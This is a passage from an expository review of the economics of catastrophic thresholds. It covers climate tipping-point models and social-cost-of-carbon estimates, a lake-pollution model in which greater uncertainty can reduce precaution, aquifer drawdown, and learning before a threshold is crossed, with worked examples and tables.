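Deopa and Rinaldo apply their detection method to the Cantareira reservoirs, which supply the São Paumlo metropolitan area. The reservoirs began to empty quickly in early 2013 and had exhausted their operational capacity by July 2014. After estimating how the reservoirs' dynamics had changed, they concluded that the method could have alerted the water company more than six months before it changed its pumping. They calculate that acting on the alert would have substantially delayed the depletion and might have prevented it. These are reconstructions after the fact, and an operator at the time would also have had to decide how many false alarms to accept.

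Polasky and colleagues assume that the manager knows the hazard and never learns more about it. If a constant hazard threatens only slower growth and the payoff is linear, the best stock is the same for any value of λ, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the event destroys the fish, the best stock depends directly on λ. When the hazard also depends on the stock, the manager needs to know how steeply it changes, and can learn little about the hazard at one stock level from fifty uneventful years at another. Polasky and colleagues don't consider trying different stock levels to learn about the hazard. They also allow for only one shift, so their rule doesn't cover an event that raises the risk of later ones.

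## Catastrophes that make the next one more likely

Some catastrophes don't change the stock or its growth, but do harm by making a later, worse event more likely. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, give the example of a heavily indebted government. If it borrows so much that investors stop trusting it to repay, interest rates jump. The country's farms and factories still produce as much as before, but a default is now more likely. The loss of trust is a precursor to the terminal event, which is the default.

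### A precursor compared with a loss of output

Suppose that a system yields a constant benefit of 1 a year, that the manager discounts at 4 per cent, and that a terminal event with a hazard of 1 per cent a year would end all benefits. The system is worth 1/(0.04 + 0.01), or 20. If a precursor raises the terminal hazard to 5 per cent, the annual benefit is still 1, but the value falls to 1/(0.04 + 0.05), or about 11.1. A degradation that permanently removed 44 per cent of the benefit would reduce the value by the same amount, since 0.556/0.05 is also 11.1. A measure of harm based on lost output would count the degradation but miss the precursor.

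| | Before | After the precursor | After a 44% loss of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per year | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Terminal hazard per year | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Value of the system | 20 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Effective discount rate | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Gain from cutting the hazard by one point for good | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Gain from halving the hazard for good | 2.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

The higher hazard makes the manager discount the future more, as any threat of total collapse would. In the benchmark fishery, with these rates, the optimal stock falls from 0.475 to 0.455. A 44 per cent fall in the price of fish would cost the owner as much as the higher hazard does, but would leave the optimal stock at 0.475.

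The value of safety also changes. Once the hazard is 5 per cent, removing one percentage point adds only 1.4 in value, because the remaining 4 per cent hazard will probably end the system before long anyway. Halving the hazard adds more than it did at 1 per cent, because it now removes 2.5 points instead of 0.5.

The fish survive a precursor, so the threat of one works like the threat of slower growth in the linear fishery. If the precursor's hazard is constant, the best stock before it happens stays at 0.475. If the hazard is 0.1 × (1 − s) a year, so that more fish make a precursor less likely, the best stock rises to 0.53. In this fishery, the threat of a precursor never justifies keeping fewer fish beforehand, although a direct threat of collapse can.

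The loss caused by a precursor depends on how much the later event would destroy. If the later event cut the benefit by 5 per cent instead of ending it, raising its hazard from 1 to 5 per cent would reduce the system's value by only 1.8 per cent. Climate models differ greatly in the size of this later loss.

### How one tipping point can set off another

Climate scientists call part of the Earth system a tipping element if a small disturbance can switch it into a qualitatively different state. Carbon Brief's *Exploring the risks of ‘cascading’ tipping points in a warming world* (2025) reports that scientists have identified more than 25 parts of the climate system that probably have tipping points. *Interacting climate tipping points may fall like dominoes* (Alberts, 2021) describes a risk analysis of five of them: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic overturning circulation,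 the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño cycle. The analysis suggests that interactions between them could lower the temperatures at which they tip, and that cascades could start below 2°C of warming.

One tipping element can affect another through global temperature. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases carbon, which warms the planet and brings every other temperature threshold closer. Some links are direct, as when meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation. Links can also be stabilising, so that crossing one threshold makes crossing another less likely.

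Economists study these effects with integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the world economy with a simple climate model. In William Nordhaus's widely used DICE model, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The models yield a social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of CO₂. The optimal carbon tax equals this cost if the world follows the best path.

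### One unknown threshold

Lemoine and Traeger's 2012 paper and its journal version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), add one tipping point to DICE, with a fixed but unknown temperature threshold. In the 2012 paper's base case, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C above the 1900 level, with an expected value of 2.5°C as of 2005. The risk of crossing it with each further 0.1°C of warming rises from 2.8 per cent at the 2005 temperature to 4.4 per cent at 2°C, because the range of possible thresholds narrows as the temperature rises.

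The two authors examine two kinds of tipping separately. In one, the long-run warming from a doubling of CO₂ jumps from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C. In the other, CO₂ leaves the atmosphere 25, 50 or 75 per cent more slowly. They split the effect on policy into a "differential welfare impact", which arises because a tonne emitted today may do more harm after tipping than before, and a "marginal hazard effect", which arises because the tonne makes tipping more likely. These effects generalise the last two terms in the fishery rule for the steady stock.

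Without a tipping point, the optimal tax in 2015 is near $10 per tonne of CO₂. The strongest version of the warming feedback raises it to $13.50, and the strongest version of the weakened sinks raises it to $14. Peak warming on the optimal path falls from 3.3°C to 2.8°C with the feedback and to 3.0°C with the weakened sinks. Under the paper's prior, warming of 3.3°C would have a 73 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and warming of 2.8°C would have a 58 per cent chance. As in the aquifer example, the planner takes precautions but is still more likely than not to cross the threshold.

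Wiskich also models one unknown temperature threshold and finds that emissions rebound shortly before and during a long period of peak temperature. In this model, learning that tipping has not occurred lowers the tax.

### Three thresholds that interact

Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, put three tipping points into the same kind of model. An early draft, *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014), describes the design in detail. One tipping point raises the warming caused by doubled CO₂ from 3°C to 5°C. Another halves the rate at which CO₂ leaves the air. The third makes economic damage grow with the cube of temperature instead of its square. Each threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 7.8°C. With three thresholds in that range, the planner in 2005 expects to cross the first at 2.5°C.

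The thresholds are independent, but the first two tipping points make the others more likely because they cause more warming. Suppose the world has warmed by 2°C and the CO₂ already in the air will eventually take it to 2.5°C. This extra half degree has a 16 per cent chance of crossing at least one of two remaining thresholds. If the warming feedback tips now, the same CO₂ leads to about 4.2°C, and the chance rises to 61 per cent. A planner can lower that chance by cutting emissions sharply after the first crossing, and the model's planner takes this response into account in advance.

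In the draft, the three tipping points together raise the optimal tax in 2015 from $5.7 to $11 per tonne of CO₂. Separately, the damage tipping point adds $2.4, the feedback $1.5 and the weakened sinks $1.1. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by only 5 per cent in 2015, but by 30 per cent in 2050. Lemoine and Traeger point out that without interactions the joint effect should be smaller than the sum, because a tax that helps avoid one threshold also helps avoid the others. Interactions therefore add more than 5 per cent in 2015. Even so, they conclude that adding up the results of separate studies gives a fair first approximation, which seems reasonable for the 2015 tax but less so for the 2050 tax.

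The published article reports that tipping points nearly double today's optimal tax, lower peak warming by about 1°C, and increase the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 per cent.

The doubling starts from a low base. Nordhaus had added an allowance for catastrophes to the damages in DICE, and it made up about half of the damage at 1°C of warming. Lemoine and Traeger removed it so they could model tipping points explicitly. This probably explains much of the difference between their baseline of $5.7 and the $10 in their single-threshold paper. A tax of $11 is about double the first figure but only 10 per cent above the second.

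### Larger and smaller estimates

Yeo (2015), in *Cost of carbon should be 200% higher today, say economists*, describes a model by Lontzek, Cai, Judd and Lenton in which tipping reduces world output by 10 per cent over 50 years. Their carbon price rises by about half, from $37 to $56 per tonne of carbon, or from about $10 to $15 per tonne of CO₂. With a faster and more damaging event, the price rises by 200 per cent.

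In *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016) modelled a climate in which crossing some tipping points makes others so much more likely that the social cost of carbon jumps at the moment of crossing. They reported an increase in the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO₂, though part of the increase reflects their assumptions about policymakers' attitudes to uncertainty. The best policy in their model stops emissions by mid-century and keeps warming below 1.5°C.

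Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) arrived at a much smaller figure in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*. They found 52 papers on the economics of climate tipping points, of which 21 represented the underlying physics. They rebuilt published models of eight tipping points in a single framework and ran it 10,000 times with different parameter values on a fixed path of emissions. Tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5 per cent, from $52.03 to $64.80 per tonne of CO₂.

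| Tipping point | Change in the expected social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane from the sea floor | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective ice and snow | −1.7% |

The two largest entries are releases of greenhouse gas, which cause harm by warming the planet further. The entry for the Atlantic circulation is negative because its slowdown cools some countries that would otherwise suffer from the heat. The entry for the loss of ice and snow is negative because the warming effect of melting ice is constant in standard models, whereas here it weakens as less ice remains.

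The eight tipping points' separate effects sum to 24.5 per cent, the same as their joint effect, because reinforcing and offsetting interactions happen to cancel out. For the six that cause net harm, the joint effect is 28.9 per cent and the sum is 27.6 per cent. Dietz and colleagues leave out 12 of the 56 possible interactions and say their overall estimate is probably too low.

### The dispute over a 1.4 per cent loss

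Their estimate that the eight tipping points would reduce world consumption per head by only about 1.4 per cent at 6°C of warming attracted strong criticism. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022), in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, called this inconceivable, since the Earth was last that warm some 40 million years ago. (Lenton had also co-written the eightfold estimate.) They disputed the claim that a weaker Atlantic circulation could bring economic gains, because other research predicts a catastrophic fall in food production. They also criticised a sensitivity test in which damage outside the market economy, such as harm to health and ecosystems, grows with the square of temperature. The test assumes a loss of 2 per cent at 2.5°C, so the loss would not become total until about 17.7°C.

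In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered that the 1.4 per cent is only the extra loss from tipping, on top of much larger damage from climate change as a whole. They added that most of their analysis doesn't use the disputed function, and that Keen and colleagues' alternative treats all American spending on environmental controls in the 1990s as if it were aimed at climate change.

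The reply clears up the misreading, but the figure still depends on which harms the models include. The Amazon model, for example, includes only the 50 billion tonnes of carbon that a dying forest would release over 50 years, about as much as five years of current emissions. It leaves out the value of the lost species and everything else the forest does. The 0.1 per cent effect is therefore closer to an estimate of the harm from that carbon than of the forest's full value.

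### Why the carbon prices differ

| Model | Tipping points | Price per tonne of CO₂, without and with tipping | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues | eight | $52 and $65 | 24.5% |
| Lemoine and Traeger, 2012 | one, unknown threshold | about $10 and up to $14 | about 40% |
| Lontzek and colleagues, reported by Yeo | one kind of event, 10% of output lost | about $10 and $15 | about 50% |
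| Lemoine and Traeger, 2014 draft | three, unknown thresholds | $5.7 and $11 | about 90% |
| Cai and colleagues | several, interacting | $15 and $116 | nearly 700% |

The prices are for different years and emissions paths, so the percentages are easier to compare than the dollars. Much of the gap comes from how much damage the modellers assume tipping does. Lontzek and colleagues' price rises by 50 or 200 per cent depending on the speed and size of the loss. In their main case, Dietz and colleagues assume that warming partly lowers the level of income and partly slows its growth. If warming affects only growth, tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by 87 per cent, from a base already in the thousands of dollars, though the authors say the latest evidence doesn't support this extreme.

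The expected increase also depends on risk aversion, rising from 24.5 to 58.2 per cent when Dietz and colleagues assume a stronger aversion to risk. The median increase is only 22 per cent, as a few disastrous runs raise the average. Their results suggest that risk aversion matters far more than interactions, which add at most 1.3 percentage points. Risk aversion probably also explains much of Cai and colleagues' result, although interactions matter more in their model because the later events are more costly.

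The models also differ in what triggers tipping. According to Dietz and colleagues, the Amazon in Cai and colleagues' model can tip in any period, with a probability that rises with temperature. Under this hazard-rate formulation, each tonne of CO₂ adds to the risk for as long as it keeps the planet warmer. In Lemoine and Traeger's models, a tonne adds to the risk only if it helps push the temperature to a new record.

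### Several threats at once

Threats can affect each other even when none makes another more likely, because society has to pay for protection against all of them out of the same income. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argued that assessing one catastrophe in isolation can mislead when others are possible. In their model, society can reduce each hazard through a single up-front investment. *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016; journal version 2017) lets society reduce hazards gradually.

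In their model, society has an income of 1 a year and spends part of it on limiting one or more kinds of pollution. The hazard of each catastrophe is proportional to its own stock of pollution. Each time a catastrophe strikes, it permanently reduces the satisfaction that people get from every unit they consume, and it can strike again. If c is consumption, ρ the discount rate and P the stock of pollution, holding pollution constant is worth

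−1/[c(ρ − DP)],

where D combines the damage per event with the sensitivity of the hazard to pollution. Utility is −1/c, so values are negative. A terminal hazard raises the rate at which a manager discounts the future, but here DP lowers it. People expect to be worse off after more catastrophes, which makes an extra unit of consumption worth more to them later.

Tsur and Zemel's numerical example assumes a discount rate of 3 per cent, pollution that decays at 1 per cent a year, and threats that would each take half of society's income to eliminate. The table compares spending on a threat when it is the only one with spending on the same threat when there is a second, identical one. Tsur and Zemel report the second and fourth rows, and the other two follow from their formulas.

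| Damage parameter D | Income spent on the threat when it is alone | Income spent on each of two identical threats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A second threat increases the total hazard, which makes protection more valuable, but it also takes up income, which makes further spending more painful. When the damage is low, society still consumes a lot and can afford to spend more on each threat, but when the damage is high, consumption is already low and society spends less on each. With two severe threats, society consumes only 2 per cent of its income, partly because the chosen numbers imply that eliminating both threats would take all of it.

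Unequal threats compete more directly. If D is 0.001 for one and 0.01 for the other, society spends half its income to eliminate the severe threat and 0.3 on the mild one, instead of the 0.4 it would spend if the mild threat were alone. Adding the mild threat doesn't change spending on the severe one.

Terminal threats create a similar problem for anyone who evaluates safety projects one at a time. Suppose that the 5 per cent terminal hazard in the opening example is the sum of two independent dangers of 1 and 4 per cent. Removing both raises the system's value from 11.1 to 25, a gain of 13.9. Valuing the removal of each danger while the other remains gives gains of 1.4 and 8.9, which together understate the combined gain by about a quarter. If the other danger is ignored each time, the gains are 5 and 12.5, and their sum is about a quarter too high.

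## Why greater uncertainty can reduce precaution

Most of the models so far compare a manager who faces a threat with one who doesn't. Two managers can also face the same threat and differ only in how sure they are about the threshold's location. *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (Brozović and Schlenker, 2011) presents a model in which growing uncertainty can first strengthen the case for precaution and then weaken it, so the less certain manager should not always be more careful.

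### A lake that can recover within a year

Their model is the polluted lake from the first section. Let c be the combined load, which is the year's discharge plus the natural inflow and the share B of last year's phosphorus. The random shock v is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Next year's pollution X′ depends on whether the total reaches the threshold X_c:

X′ = c + v if c + v < X_c, and X′ = c + v + r otherwise,

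where r is the recycled phosphorus. As before, k is society's gain from each unit discharged, the harm is the square of the pollution stock, and δ is the discount factor.

The threshold is reversible, since recycling stops as soon as a year's load and shock add up to less than X_c. The manager can also set the discharge at any level, so a lower discharge next year makes up for a bad shock this year. Brozović and Schlenker prove that the best combined load is therefore the same every year, however polluted the lake is. A crossing costs the manager a fixed sum, counted in next year's welfare:

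L = r(Bk + 2X_c + r).

The term Bk appears because some of the recycled phosphorus carries over, and the manager has to discharge less to offset it. The other terms measure the harm from dirtier water.

One more unit of discharge earns k today. Next year it costs Bk + 2E[X′], where E[X′] is expected pollution, and it also makes a crossing more likely. If d = X_c − c is the distance from the load to the threshold, the extra chance of a crossing is φ(d/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At the best load, the gain and the costs are equal:

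k = δ[Bk + 2E[X′] + L × φ(d/σ)/σ].

Rearranging gives expected pollution under the best policy:

E[X′] = (k/2)(1/δ − B) − ½ × L × φ(d/σ)/σ.

The first term is the familiar target for a lake that is certain to stay on one side of the threshold. The second term is precaution, measured by expected next-period state. It is half the loss from a crossing, multiplied by the extra risk that one more unit of discharge brings. The best combined load is E[X′] minus the expected recycling:

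c = (k/2)(1/δ − B) − r[1 − Φ(d/σ)] − ½ × L × φ(d/σ)/σ,

where 1 − Φ(d/σ) is the probability of a crossing.

Brozović and Schlenker use k = 1.5, δ = 0.99, B = 0.1, r = 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 0.14). These values give a target of 0.683. If the threshold is 0.2 above the target, crossing it costs 0.42, the manager's earnings from 0.28 units of discharge. The manager discharges about 0.5 units a year, so this catastrophe costs little more than half a year's earnings.

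### What a small cut buys

The loss L does not depend on how uncertain the manager is. The effect of uncertainty on precaution therefore comes almost entirely from φ(d/σ)/σ, the fall in the chance of a crossing for each unit by which the manager cuts the load. If the threshold is one unit above the load, the values are:

| Standard deviation σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of crossing, per unit of cut | 0.0005 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

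When σ = 0.25, the manager is almost certain not to cross the threshold, so a small cut barely reduces the risk. When σ = 4, crossing is a serious possibility, but the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, so a small cut is unlikely to prevent it. The cut reduces the probability of crossing most when σ = d, that is, when the expected threshold is one standard deviation away.

This pattern holds only when the load is some distance from the expected threshold. Pannell Discussions' blog post *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* considers a manager whose load is just below it. If the manager knows that the threshold is at 0.50, preventing a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents a certain disaster. If 0.50 is only the best guess, preventing the same rise lowers the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points in the post's example. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2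 implies the same figure. For this manager, the value of a cut falls from the start as uncertainty grows.

One reader, who had co-written a study of a threshold in Australia's Goulburn Broken catchment, added that in a system exposed to shocks, precaution should also depend on the distance to the threshold. Far from the threshold there is little risk, and very close to it the system will probably cross soon whatever the manager does. Brozović and Schlenker's graphs show the same pattern. They plot the best phosphorus load against the threshold's location for six noise levels between 0.025 and 0.4. With σ = 0.2, the best load is lowest when the threshold is at about 0.4, and it is high again when the threshold is at 1.4. If the threshold is very low, the lake will recycle phosphorus anyway, so the manager has no reason to take precautions against it.

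### Noise in the lake and ignorance in the manager

Brozović and Schlenker study two kinds of uncertainty. The first is noise in the lake, such as wet and dry years, which makes the outcome uncertain even if the manager knows the threshold exactly. For noise, they prove that:

- whatever the other parameters, there is some threshold location at which a little more noise lowers the best load;
- for any given threshold, more noise raises the best load once the noise is large enough;
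- as the noise grows without limit, expected pollution returns to the target, so precaution disappears.

They represent the second kind of uncertainty, the manager's ignorance of where the threshold is, by a prior with standard deviation σ_X. The best load then follows the same formula, averaged over the possible thresholds. They prove that widening the prior can first lower and then raise the best load, and that the effect of further widening shrinks as the prior becomes very wide.

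When the threshold's known or expected location is 0.2 above the target, solving their formulas gives the following amounts of precaution, measured by expected pollution.

| Standard deviation | Noise varies, threshold known | Prior varies, noise fixed at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.111 |
| 0.4 | 0.137 | 0.102 |
| 1.0 | 0.079 | 0.055 |

Precaution peaks at a noise level of about 0.35 in the first case and at a prior width of about 0.25 in the second. The second peak comes at a lower value because the noise is still present and its variance adds to that of the prior. For a single year's decision, the manager can almost treat the noise and the prior as one larger uncertainty. Over many years they differ, because observation can narrow the prior but not the noise. The manager in this model never revises the prior, however long the lake stays clear.

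Uncertainty about how much phosphorus the lake recycles lowers the best load. The harm from pollution grows with the square of pollution, so the variance in recycling adds to the loss L. If a manager is unsure both where the threshold is and how bad crossing it would be, the two uncertainties can therefore have opposite effects on the best load.

The two ways of measuring precaution can also disagree. Brozović and Schlenker prove that the best load and expected pollution always move together as the prior widens, but their proof keeps the threshold at one location while the manager's beliefs change. The result does not always hold if the manager calculates expected pollution from those beliefs. In the example above, widening the prior from 0.25 to 0.4 lowers the best load from 0.546 to 0.539, so the manager is slightly more cautious when precaution is measured by the control. But the perceived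 chance of a crossing rises from 12 to 21 per cent, and the recycling that comes with a crossing raises expected pollution from 0.570 to 0.581, so the manager is less cautious when precaution is measured by the expected next-period state.

### Optimists and pessimists

Brozović and Schlenker use the result to explain a common dispute among regulators. Until they know more, some want to cut pollution at once and others want to avoid costly cuts. The two sides may agree about the science and the aims of policy, and differ only in how uncertain they are. In the 2007 version's climate change example, pessimists and optimists both expect the threshold to be 0.2 above the target, but the standard deviation of the prior is 0.4 for pessimists and 0.1 for optimists. Learning more would then justify more precaution for the pessimists and less for the optimists.

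In this calculation, the two groups should take almost the same precaution today, 0.102 and 0.095, so their beliefs don't explain why only one side wants cuts now. The priors also seem to be assigned to the wrong groups. People who want cuts until they know more expect to relax later, which fits the narrower prior, while people who want to wait for better knowledge before cutting fit the wider one. The calculation also keeps the best guess fixed as uncertainty shrinks, but a real discovery usually changes the best guess too. Still, two people with the same aims and the same model can disagree about whether better knowledge would call for more restraint.

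### An apparently rational route to collapse

Brozović and Schlenker took their parameters from an earlier paper with a more worrying conclusion. In *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems: an apparently rational route to collapse*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003) described a manager who maximises expected utility and learns from the data, but still drives the lake through repeated collapses and recoveries.

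Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, explain that this manager considers only two hypotheses, that the lake never recycles phosphorus or that it always does. The real lake recycles phosphorus only above a threshold, which neither hypothesis includes. Boettiger (2012), in *robust control uncertainty reading notes*, calls the learning passive because the manager updates the odds between two given models and does not plan actions in order to learn.

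While the lake is clear, the data favour the hypothesis of no recycling, and a manager who believes it sets the combined load at the target of 0.683. If the real threshold is 0.75 and the noise level is 0.14, the lake then has a 32 per cent chance of crossing the threshold each year. After a crossing, the data begin to favour constant recycling, so the manager lowers the load towards 0.483. The lake clears, the data favour no recycling again, and the manager raises the load.

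Under Brozović and Schlenker's formula, a manager who knew about the threshold at 0.75 would set the load at 0.525 and face about a 6 per cent chance of crossing the threshold each year. They therefore reply to Peterson and colleagues that the collapses happen because the manager cannot recognise that a threshold exists, and that maximising utility does not in itself lead to collapse. They argue that some precaution is worthwhile even if people only suspect a threshold.

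The reply shows that utility maximisation itself is not at fault, but a manager using it can still leave out the right hypothesis without knowing it, and years of clear water would not reveal the omission. In Brozović and Schlenker's model, the manager knows that there is exactly one threshold, how much phosphorus the lake recycles beyond it, and how large the lake's random fluctuations are. Bond and Loomis kept the lake setting but gave the manager two hypotheses, one with a threshold at 0.2 and the other at 0.7.

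The two models also differ in timing. In Peterson and colleagues' lake, this year's discharge can trigger recycling only in later years. Brozović and Schlenker let it trigger recycling at once. They consider this more realistic, and it lets them solve the problem exactly. They report that the earlier studies, which relied on numerical approximations, found the best policy insensitive to how close the threshold was.

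### Testing the argument on an aquifer

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The manager should cut the load as long as the loss from crossing, multiplied by the fall in the chance of crossing, exceeds the cost of the cut.
2. Neither the loss nor the cost depends on how uncertain the manager is.
3. As the manager's beliefs spread out around the same best guess, the fall in the chance of crossing that a given cut buys first rises and then falls.

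Precaution therefore rises and then falls as uncertainty increases. Diekert, who modelled several users sharing a resource with a threshold, cites this result and attributes it to the trade-off between the cost of control and the gain from reducing risk.

The conclusion that greater uncertainty can reduce precaution seems to conflict with work on aquifers. Brozović and Schlenker cite Tsur and Zemel's 2004 article on endangered aquifers for the finding that more uncertainty always makes the manager more careful when only the threshold's location is uncertain. They reconcile the two by noting that, in that literature, more uncertainty means a higher hazard rate. In Tsur and Zemel's models, a higher hazard rate does call for more care when only the threshold's location is unknown, but a wider prior does not necessarily raise the hazard rate.

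This is easy to check with a uniform prior. Suppose a full aquifer has a stock of 1 and the town thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, so its best guess is 0.5. The town has drawn the stock down to 0.7 without harm. The risk per unit of further drawdown is again f/F.

Suppose the threshold is uniformly distributed between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, and the stock has fallen to 0.7 without crossing it. If w = 0.1, the threshold can't be above 0.6, so a small further drawdown carries no risk. If w = 0.2, the threshold may be just below the current stock, and the risk per unit of drawdown jumps to 1/0.4, or 2.5. Widening the prior further spreads the same probability over more levels below the stock, so the risk falls to 2 at w = 0.3 and 1.67 at w = 0.4.

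The town faces the same payoffs as in the earlier aquifer example, where keeping the stock a distance q below full is worth 2q − q² and crossing the threshold destroys the aquifer. A full aquifer has a stock of 1, and the benchmark stock is 0.

| Half-width w | Risk per unit at a stock of 0.7 | Stock at which the town stops | Chance of losing the aquifer on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known threshold) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
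| 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.53 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.49 | 51% |

Precaution, measured by stock, rises until w is about 0.12, where the town stops at 0.62, and then falls. With a narrow prior, the town can avoid all risk by stopping at the top of the dangerous range, and it gives up little water by doing so. With a wide prior, the range begins so near a full aquifer that stopping at its top would mean giving up most of the water. The town therefore enters the range, where it faces a lower risk per unit than it would with a narrower prior. At w = 0.4, it draws the aquifer down further than a town that knows the threshold is at 0.5.

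In every row the town stops well above 0, so the threat still makes it more careful than a town that faces none. This fits Tsur and Zemel's 1994 paper on groundwater, where the town keeps its stock constant within an equilibrium interval, although it would gain by pumping more if the outcome were certain. That paper compares an unknown danger with a certain outcome, whereas the table compares wide and narrow beliefs about the same danger. Widening the belief raises the risk at stock levels the town used to think safe, but lowers it at levels it already thought dangerous.

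The aquifer example also shows that the rise and fall occurs because a wider prior has to put less probability on each level, and does not depend on random shocks or a bell curve. If people became more worried about levels close to the present one without becoming less worried about any others, the risk would rise everywhere, and so would precaution. A town might become more worried in this way after reading that a neighbour's aquifer had failed at a high stock. People often describe this as becoming "more uncertain", although the town has become more pessimistic.

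### Larger losses and lasting ones

The first premise, that the manager weighs costs against expected losses, requires a single probability distribution. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) argue that nobody can specify one for many ecosystems. They find that the strategy that maximises expected utility in their lake model performs much worse when the assumed distributions are wrong. Whether uncertainty about the probabilities themselves calls for more caution is a separate question.

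Even with a single distribution, the size of the loss determines when more uncertainty starts to reduce precaution. Suppose that the expected threshold is one unit above the present load, that a cut of size y costs y², and that crossing costs K. The best cut satisfies

2y = K × φ((1 + y)/σ)/σ.

If K = 1, the best cut grows with σ until it peaks at 0.11, when σ is about 1.1, and then shrinks. If K = 100, it peaks at 3.0, when σ is about 4, and if K = 10,000, it peaks when σ is about 35. A manager with a lot to lose (a large K) has already retreated a long way from the expected threshold, and from there a wider prior mostly makes a crossing more likely. At σ = 2, more uncertainty should therefore lead the manager with K = 1 to reduce precaution and the manager with K = 100 to increase it, even though they have the same beliefs.

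The discussion below the Pannell Discussions post reached a similar conclusion. In the post's numerical example, risk aversion raised the best intensity of management only from 0.75 to 0.80. A reader, Thomas Brinsmead, replied that this small effect depended on costs and benefits being similar in size, and that losses ten or more times larger would move the best policy much further from the threshold. He compared the manager to a berry picker in fog near a cliff, who finds a few more berries closer to the edge but dies if he goes over it.

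If the loss from a crossing is infinite, the calculation gives no optimal load. A normal distribution leaves some chance of a crossing at every load, and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs the cost of any cut, whatever the value of σ. The manager would have to keep cutting forever, so this case can't support a rule that more uncertainty justifies less precaution.

Brozović and Schlenker's proofs do not cover irreversible crossings, because they rely on a crossing costing a fixed sum, which holds only if the lake can return the next year. They say that an irreversible or hysteretic threshold would "presumably" give the manager an even larger incentive to avoid it, but they do not model one. Elsewhere in the 2007 paper, they suggest that precaution may rise or fall as uncertainty resolves in a broad class of models, including irreversible ones. They base this partly on earlier lake studies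 by Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock. They see the same rise and fall in some results of the 1999 study, where the three researchers did not report it, and in a 2003 study, where the three treated it as a numerical artefact.

The aquifer example supports the suggestion for one irreversible case, but the town there can lose no more than the value of the aquifer. In a fishery that faces total collapse, a higher hazard can also make the owner fish harder. This effect is distinct from that of a wider prior, and the two can operate at once. The four cases of Polasky and colleagues call for different responses, so a result about uncertainty for one kind of event may not hold for another.

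## What can be learned before the threshold is crossed, and harm that shows only later

Unlike the lake manager in Brozović and Schlenker's model, real managers learn as they go, in four ways. They can take a step into untried territory and see whether the system survives, probe by choosing an action partly for what its result will teach them, or watch the data for signs that the system is weakening. They can also pay for outside research that doesn't require a step into untried territory, such as test wells that show how close the salt water is to an aquifer.

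### What surviving a step teaches

If a manager increases use of a system in equal steps, and the first step has a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, the rest of the prior determines what the manager should believe after that step proves safe. Under a uniform prior, the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the first ten steps. Under a geometric prior, each step carries a 10 per cent risk if the earlier steps were safe. Under a heavy-tailed prior, the chance that the threshold lies beyond step n is 9/(9 + n), which falls so slowly that very distant thresholds remain plausible.

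| Prior | Risk of step 1 | Risk of step 2 | Risk of step 3 | Chance of surviving ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over ten steps | 10% | 11.1% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Geometric | 10% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Heavy-tailed | 10% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 47% |

With the uniform prior, the risk of each further step rises as the remaining range narrows, as it did for the town drawing down its aquifer. The heavy-tailed prior suits a manager who thinks every step carries the same risk but doesn't know how large it is. Each step survived is then evidence that the risk is small.

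Surviving three steps is little evidence about which prior is right, because the chance of doing so is 70 per cent under the uniform prior, 73 under the geometric and 75 under the heavy-tailed one. The manager's estimate of the risk of the fourth step therefore still comes mostly from assumptions made before the first.

Suppose that staying put is worth 100, that each step adds a fixed gain to this value, and that crossing the threshold destroys all of it. The next step is worth taking if the gain multiplied by the chance of survival exceeds the risk of crossing multiplied by the total value so far. The table gives the number of steps the manager should plan to take.

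| Gain per step | Uniform | Geometric | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | all that are available |
| 15 | 2 | 3 | all that are available |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | all that are available |

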